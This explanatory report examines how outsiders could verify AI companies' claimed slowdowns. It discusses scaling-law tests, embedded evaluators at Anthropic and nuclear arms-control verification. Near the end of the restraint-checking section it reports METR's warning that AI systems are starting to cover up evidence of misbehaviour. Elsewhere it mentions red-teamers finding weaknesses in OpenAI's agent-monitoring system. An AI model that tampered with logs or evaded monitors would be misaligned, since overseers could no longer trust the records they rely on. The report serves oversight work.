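This example uses the illustrative scaling law from the previous section, which has a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.15. In this example, the company's largest model took 10²⁷ FLOP and reached a loss of 2.00. The table also shows a second law, with a floor of 1.80 and an exponent of 0.17, chosen to match the first at the smallest and largest test runs.

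| Training run | Loss with a floor of 1.70 | Loss with a floor of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (test) | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (test) | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (test) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (existing model) | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (not yet trained) | 1.91 | 1.95 |

The three test runs together use only about 1.1% of the compute of the existing model. But the two laws differ by only 0.01 in the tests, while they differ by 0.04 for the next large model. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.04 was equivalent to most of a year's growth in compute. The existing model helps to choose between the laws, provided that the company trained it with the same method.

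The test is better at showing room for progress than at showing a limit, because a falling curve is hard to fake. A flat curve shows only that the method tested has stopped working, and a company that wants to pretend it has reached a limit can produce one by using a worse method or poorer data. Inspectors could catch a crude attempt by comparing the test models with small models the company already sells, but they could not rule out that the company was hiding a better method.

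Some obstacles also appear only at full size. Narayanan and colleagues mention training that fails to converge and the difficulty of handling hardware faults when a run is spread over several data centres. A shortage of text would not show up in small runs either, because they need so little. Inspectors could imitate a shortage by giving the small models so little text that they have to repeat it as often as a frontier model would.

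Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability, and small models fail completely at many hard tasks. Reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, would need its own series of tests, starting with models large enough to succeed some of the time. Companies would probably resist this testing because the method and the resulting curve are among their most valuable secrets.

Even a clear result would not show why the company slowed down. It would show that the company could gain from a larger training run, but the company may lack the money or chips for one. If inspectors also confirmed that it had enough of both, it would be hard to argue that a natural limit caused the slowdown. The company might still have slowed down because it decided that serving customers was more profitable.

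### Why companies might give the wrong reason

A company whose largest training run has failed has good reason to say it held back out of caution. Failure worries investors, but describing a model as too dangerous to release makes it sound very powerful. Axios noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. A claim of restraint may also please regulators and staff, and it may persuade rivals to slow down while the company catches up.

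Sceptics already doubted Anthropic's stated reasons for restraint, though they accused it of exaggeration, not of hiding a failure. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* connected the company's June call for a slowdown with its April decision not to release Mythos, which the company said was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* notes that cynics ask why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. It argues that Anthropic's actions are quite understandable and that the company is unusual in how it justifies them. If so, Anthropic's stated reasons are a poor guide to what it would do when safety and profit conflicted.

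Suppose that every company that is deliberately holding back says so, and that a fraction *q* of companies with failed training runs say the same. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/*q*. If one in five companies with failed runs would make the claim, it multiplies the odds of restraint by five, but if nine in ten would, it multiplies them by only about 1.1. A claim is stronger evidence when a company with a failed run would find it hard to imitate. Leaving chips idle is less convincing than it looks, because a company with a failed run may have idle chips anyway.

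The opposite lie is to hide progress and claim to have reached a natural limit. A company might do this to make rivals complacent, to avoid a rule that applies above a certain level of capability, or to keep inspectors away. The lie would hurt a company that depends on investors and needs to attract researchers, and after a stock market listing it could lead to fraud charges. A military laboratory has no investors or customers to reassure, so observers should be more suspicious if it claims to have reached a limit. Small training runs are the weakest evidence against this lie, because anyone can deliberately produce a flat curve.

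Companies may also want to hide that they are holding back together. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence is largely public and includes responses from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who all agreed with the essay on the day it came out.

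Publicly endorsing a proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, and the plaintiffs may lose. But US antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors very differently from similar decisions made independently. Companies that coordinate a slowdown therefore have a reason to describe it as independent decisions or technical trouble, and to put as little as possible in writing. If they did, outsiders would lack the records that best show a slowdown was deliberate.

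The risk also makes honest statements less informative. In August, a month before the lawsuit, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted shared safety standards but would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). A company might now say it acted alone because it did, or because its lawyers told it to say so.

Amodei had anticipated this problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", whereas Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. With an exemption, companies could document a joint slowdown openly. Without one, the lawsuit may provide evidence if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, which could show why the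 companies slowed down, or that they never did.

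## What inspectors inside a company can establish

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. An evaluator could ask for the documents that show why the company slowed down, whereas the plaintiffs in the antitrust case will need a court's help to see them. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan and called them the key to verifying any pacing commitment. They would check safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training processes as well as its finished models.

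### The terms of access

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

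METR reports its findings to the public. Anthropic cannot stop it from publishing, but can make it remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified. Earlier terms were much more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a document that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing from it.

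Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners work for the government, the law entitles them to the bank's records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR is there by invitation and cannot order changes. However, it can publish its reports, while American bank examiners must by law keep theirs confidential.

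Banking also shows that inspectors can find a problem and still fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems.

Other companies have accepted less inspection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to some private information about how they used them, for a report published in the first half of 2026. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. This kind of access ends when the project ends. Altman has said that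 OpenAI will follow Anthropic in embedding evaluators, but OpenAI has not yet given them that access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, may not close that gap. Anthropic says the companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep its pledge by hiring an auditor for two weeks a year. Amodei wants a law to require embedded evaluators. The law would also set what access they get.

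### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is the best example so far of what access inside a company can produce. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. They interviewed about fifteen employees. They also examined staffing data and employee surveys, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's longer list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic had collected most of this data itself.

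The headline finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, comes from comparing the rate at which scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with the rate since then. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, so a year of recent progress equals nearly two years of earlier progress. This doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable or that Anthropic's researchers get twice as much done.

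The estimate is also rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure best.

Access to the internal models affected the result. Mowshowitz explains that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model came out, and that its rate did not otherwise change. The internal models' scores rule that out. He adds that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

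METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much lower figure, and outsiders could not have learned from benchmark scores how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

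The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now, but other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR has overlooked the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them more chips.

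Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

For progress to double while research compute stayed on its old path, labour, including work done by AI, would have to reach 3.5 times its usual level (2^(1/0.55)). If compute rose in step with labour, each would only have to double. Labour would then account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and some of that might come from hiring more people. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

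The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, but someone with access to its records could check what it did. Even if the extra spending on experiments should be attributed to AI because AI caused it, how much of the speed-up comes from experiments still matters for slowing AI research. If they explain much of the speed-up, a limit on research compute would remove much of it.

### Calling for slower progress while speeding up

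Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) draws an awkward contrast between the company's reported acceleration and the calls for a slowdown. The finding shows that Anthropic was not limiting itself to its earlier pace in the year before METR finished its work. It is poor evidence of hypocrisy, because Amodei gave the acceleration as his first reason for asking everyone to slow down. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the assessment, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, said the company broadly agreed with its conclusions.

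Amodei published his call on September 12, less than seven weeks before METR's team finished. Even if Anthropic had halved its pace that day and METR's data ran to October 29, only about a month and a half of the twelve and a half months since the October 2025 break would have been at half speed. The average acceleration would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.8, which is well within METR's margin of error, so METR could not have detected the change.

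The finding also doesn't show how fast Anthropic could have gone, since a company may hold back a good deal and still speed up. To find that out, an inspector would need to know which projects Anthropic turned down despite having the people and chips for them. The inspector could learn this from interviews and planning documents, but not from an index of test scores.

### Checking the acts of restraint one by one

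Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of verifying and auditing AI safety is premature. Companies rarely make structured, falsifiable claims about risk, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The acts of restraint that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced are easier to check because most have dates.

**The delay to pretraining.** Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had forced the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Inspectors could best confirm the delay with a plan from before the decision that scheduled the run for November, along with evidence that the chips and data would have been ready.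 Logs of what Anthropic's clusters ran in November and December would show whether a large run had started anyway under another name. METR's eleven-week assessment ended before the original start date, so it could not have checked for such a run, though its staff may have seen the plans.

A real six-week delay could still set Anthropic back only slightly. Its researchers can use the time to improve the training data, and they can use the chips for reinforcement learning or experiments. If the company's compute grows as fast as its spending on compute, which has been quadrupling every year, a run that starts six weeks later can use 4^(6/52) = 1.17 times as much compute. Even losing all six weeks of progress would reduce a year's pace by only about 12%, from 1.9 times the old rate to 1.7. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months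 apart. That matters in a race, but the delay would be hardly noticeable in the pace of AI as a whole.

Inspectors also have to watch how the company makes its schedule. A company that expects them to read its plans could schedule every run six weeks early and then present the real date as a postponement. Inspectors who are in the building when the plan is written can ask staff at the time whether they believe the dates.

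Anthropic has promised to keep any new model that "advances the frontier" out of capability research for 14 days. Inspectors could use access logs to confirm that Anthropic kept this promise, if the logs record which people and automated jobs used the model from the day training ended, and for what purpose.

How much this slows research depends on how much better the new model is at it. Suppose that it makes capability research *s* times as fast as its predecessor did, and that the company keeps using the predecessor during a wait of *w* days. The wait then costs

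*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of research at the new speed.

| The new model speeds up research by | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 20% | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

With three such models a year, each 20% better for research than the last, Anthropic would lose one week a year. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei reportedly wants in law, it would lose 30 to 45 days a year. A company may lose no time from the shorter wait. METR had ten business days, or two calendar weeks, for its own tests of Mythos 5.1, so a company that already tests a model for that long before relying on it would not have to change anything.

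The rule also has gaps. If Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, it can exempt a modest upgrade. The wait starts when training ends, but a model is already useful shortly before that. Staff could also use the model immediately for safety research that happens to improve capability. Amodei presents the waiting period as experimental and a small first step, which seems fair. At this length, its main use is probably to give evaluators a fixed period in which to object.

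**Paused releases.** Anthropic also counts pauses in its model launches among its voluntary steps. An inspector could confirm a pause by checking the launch plan and the record of the decision to depart from it. But pausing releases does not necessarily slow research, and can even speed it up by freeing chips and staff that would have served customers. The access log is again the more useful record. If Anthropic's researchers kept using the model every day during the pause, the pause protected the public from misuse but did not slow frontier AI development.

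Altman and OpenAI told the public that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July break-in. Inspectors could check this directly by comparing copies of the model saved on the first and last days of the halt. Training changes a model's weights, so the weights in the two copies should be identical if the model wasn't trained in between. OpenAI could have trained another copy elsewhere, so the inspectors would also need the job records from all its clusters.

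Even a perfect match would not show how much progress OpenAI gave up by halting. If the idle chips were used for pretraining or experiments, OpenAI may have lost very little time on later models. The larger run that stayed on hold in August is better evidence that OpenAI gave something up, and inspectors could compare its originally scheduled start with the date it began.

All of these checks rely on logs, and AI agents now do much of the work that the logs record. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system. An inspector who receives a log that shows no violations therefore needs to know which people and agents could have edited it.

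### Who pays, and who can walk away

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need AI companies' money, but only they can give it the access it needs. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have provided access and tokens.

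Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's by these criteria, because Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025 and helps its own clients use Claude.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would force many of these staff to step aside, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

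METR's record partly answers the charge about social ties, because METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research catastrophically, and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the size and framing of a staff survey on which Anthropic had relied, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

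Gyges's point about authority is stronger. Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. Threatening to do so would be less useful than it looks, because METR could announce that it had lost access, and outsiders would draw their own conclusions. But this restrains Anthropic only while it cares what outsiders think, and it would care least if it believed it was about to win the race, which is the situation that worries people most.

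### Findings that nobody else can check

The lighter review in October was published with no redactions, but the deeper assessment in November lost most of its best evidence to them. This is partly to be expected, since an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. But the terms also seem to have been different. Anthropic had spoken in October of narrow categories fixed in advance, whereas METR wrote that for the November assessment Anthropic "had rights to redact any non-public information". Work on that assessment had begun in August, so older terms may have applied. If Anthropic keeps the broader right, what evaluators can publish will depend on how much it chooses to redact.

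METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they cannot judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks is among the hidden parts, even though one of the assessment's most alarming findings is that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

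In late November, Liam Byrne, the Commons committee's chair, asked Anthropic for the full text. White refused on December 4 because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White also conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

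Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's worry that publishing the evidence would speed up its rivals is serious, especially for people who want AI to slow down, but a few legislators or a second team of evaluators could read the evidence without passing it on and say whether they agreed with METR. Each additional reader does add some risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team could provide such a test by repeating METR's analysis on the same data.

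### Whether staff can speak freely

Evaluators can't ask for a document they don't know exists, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

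The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak may have passed on something that METR had no need to see, or OpenAI may have used a confidentiality rule to punish people for being candid. Either could have much the same effect on their former colleagues. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will be tempted to have none, and the evaluator won't know whether the employee is holding back or has nothing to report. Companies could reduce the problem by writing down what staff may tell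 evaluators before they arrive, and by letting someone outside the company investigate any alleged breach.

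## What nuclear arms control teaches about proving restraint

Embedded evaluators enter a company by invitation and depend on its staff to tell them where to look. Governments that distrust each other can't count on being invited or on staff being candid, but they have still checked one another's nuclear weapons for more than half a century, with mixed success. Many proposals for an international limit on AI borrow from that experience.

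### Counting missiles

The START treaties between Washington and Moscow are the fullest example of rivals checking each other's compliance. START I, signed in 1991, cut both sides' long-range missiles and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Verification began with each government declaring to the other how many missiles it had, of which types, and at which bases. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that this detail helps even if the declaration is false, because an inspector can disprove the figure for one base with a single visit but would need to know about many bases to disprove a national total. Under START I, inspectors made baseline visits to confirm the starting figures. After that, each side had to notify the other when it moved or destroyed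 a missile, so both kept a running account that inspectors could check on later visits.

New START allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, an inspection went roughly as follows.

1. The inspectors arrived in the country and only then named the base they wanted to see.
2. The hosts stopped moving missiles there and said how many warheads each one carried.
3. The inspectors chose a missile.
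4. The hosts opened its front end and put a soft cover over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

These inspectors saw only declared sites. Each side looked for secret ones with its *national technical means*, a state's own tools for watching others without their cooperation, such as satellites and intercepts. The first US–Soviet limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, relied on such tools alone because Moscow refused inspections. Both sides also accepted rules against concealment. They could not jam satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets, and START I banned them from encrypting the data missiles transmit in flight tests, with 11 exceptions a year.

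A satellite image may show a suspicious building but not what is inside. Some agreements therefore allow *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors can visit almost any place in a country to settle a suspicion. Governments dislike these much more than visits to sites they have chosen to declare.

Baker counts only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the three US–Russian treaties with extensive inspections. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, later said Russia had disguised the tests by flying the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some types of missile, and a short way from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied the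 accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively considers American monitoring adequate in this case, but the United States took years to make a public accusation.

None of these arrangements is working now. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, according to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

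Talks on a replacement for New START had still not begun at the end of September (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Inspectors have nothing to check in such a statement. New START's inspections ended because of a pandemic and then a political quarrel, so better measurement would not have saved them.

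### Accounting for plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. These countries may still run nuclear power stations, but they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they divert no uranium or plutonium to bombs. Tracking the material makes sense because it is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain.

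The IAEA's basic method resembles a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors divide a plant into areas and periodically compare the books with what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurement and no theft or loss, the result would be zero. Inspectors worry when it approaches a *significant quantity*, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. A state might take this much at once (abrupt diversion, in the glossary's terms) or a little at a time (protracted diversion).

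Inspectors also have to detect the loss of material in time. For each material, the table shows the IAEA's estimate of how long a prepared state needs to turn it into bomb parts, alongside the detection goal that Cochran (2005) lists in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The goals apply where the IAEA has not ruled out secret nuclear activities.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
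|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Their pure compounds, and fresh fuel containing plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Cochran thinks the estimated times for turning metal into bomb parts are realistic. In 1945, Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. At that pace, a one-month detection goal is too long to catch a diversion before the parts are finished, and diplomats would need more than a month to stop it. Cochran has also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, or around 1 kg for plutonium.

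Measurement error is a more basic problem. It is worst at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) gave a maximum of 8,000 kg of plutonium a year for the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* on an American nuclear agreement with Japan puts the measurement uncertainty at 1%. If that is the standard deviation of the yearly balance, it comes to 80 kg for a plant handling 8,000 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

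With a measurement standard deviation of 80 kg, inspectors who accept a 5% risk of a false alarm can raise an alarm only when more than 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg appears to be missing. A diversion has a 95% chance of triggering that alarm only if it reaches 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If the operator takes 8 kg, one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm is 6%, compared with 5% if the operator takes nothing. To catch 8 kg with 95% probability, inspectors would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of what passes through the plant.

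Monthly checks make an abrupt diversion easier to detect. If the error is proportional to the amount handled, the monthly standard deviation is 6.7 kg, and the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg in a single month rises to 33%. But twelve tests a year bring a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, and an operator could still spread the diversion of 8 kg over a year by taking two thirds of a kilogram each month. Adding up the monthly results reduces the standard deviation for the year to 23 kg if their errors are independent, but it remains 80 kg if a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month.

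Large amounts of plutonium can go missing unnoticed. In 2005, staff at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed cell, probably for about eight months. The liquid contained around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

Inspectors therefore add cameras, tamper-evident seals, checks of the building's design and surprise visits, which make it harder to carry plutonium out of the plant. Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which those safeguards were not designed to find. The negotiators had assumed intelligence agencies would find and report such facilities, and many governments would have rejected inspectors with wider access.

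After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to many more places. It applies only to countries that accept it, and inspectors still depend heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. Even then, the IAEA often can't reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

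### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a monitoring network anyway, and about 300 of the 321 planned stations are working.

Of the planned stations, 170 record seismic waves in the ground, 11 record sound in the oceans, and 60 record low-frequency sound in the air. Analysts locate the source by comparing when the waves reach different stations. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also detect radioactive xenon. A chemical explosion can shake the ground like a nuclear one, but it does not release radioactive xenon.

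According to Baker, the network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The first, in 2006, was smaller than a kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon two weeks later.

The treaty organisation says it can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. In regions with many stations, it can often detect much smaller ones. A standard formula for hard rock in Central Asia relates the seismic magnitude *m* to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

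*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

A state can weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, in theory by a factor of about 70. This makes small events very hard to interpret. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test on June 22, 2020, and later gave its magnitude as 2.75. By the formula, that magnitude corresponds to an explosion of about 5 tonnes if rock closely surrounded the device, but about 380 tonnes if the device was in a large cavity. China denied the accusation. The treaty organisation said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two events twelve seconds apart, but they were too small for it to determine the cause.

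The United States has made similar accusations against Russia. In 2019, the head of its Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard. Inspectors could drill at a suspected site to settle such a dispute, but they have no right to until the treaty is in force.

Monitoring can also make a compliant state look guilty. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic signal than the rock under the main Soviet site. An analyst who applied a standard Nevada formula to a permitted 150-kiloton Soviet test would have estimated its yield at more than 450 kilotons. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations, and American seismologists objected that the government had not allowed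 enough for this difference.

### Iraq, South Africa and the Soviet Union

After the Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had without inspectors and kept poor records. When Iraq later disclosed the destruction, inspectors could dig up fragments of bombs and missiles, but could not tell how much anthrax it had made or poured away. Iraq had also lied so often that few people believed its accounts. It did not admit that it had produced biological weapons until 1995, shortly before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and revealed more.

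By 2002, a lack of evidence did little to persuade American intelligence agencies that Iraq had no weapons programmes, because Iraq was good at hiding things. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that the agencies based their belief in continuing programmes almost entirely on presumption. By Bayes' rule, if inspectors would find hidden weapons only 20% of the time, a fruitless search multiplies the odds that there are none by just 1/0.8, or 1.25. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

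South Africa was much more convincing. It had built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them in secret, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. The government had shredded many of the weapons documents, but the enrichment plant's operating records and the uranium survived. Inspectors used years of those records to compare the uranium-235 that had entered the plant with the amounts in its product and waste. The first calculation left an apparent discrepancy, but after further work the IAEA judged that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The government also let inspectors visit places beyond those it had declared.

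South Africa convinced inspectors that it had given up its nuclear weapons because it wanted to be believed and still had material they could measure. Some uncertainty remained because inspectors could not measure old waste perfectly. A government that wanted to hide one bomb's worth of uranium might have managed it, but South Africa's conduct made that unlikely.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging of these cases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. It also allows laboratories to keep dangerous germs for purposes such as developing vaccines, so whether a laboratory is violating the convention depends on why it keeps them. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme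 eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. Clear evidence of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. When American and British teams visited Soviet laboratories in January 1991, their hosts still said the equipment was defensive. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. A very large violation had lasted nearly two decades, and the doubt ended mostly because people disclosed it.

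### When transparency threatens security

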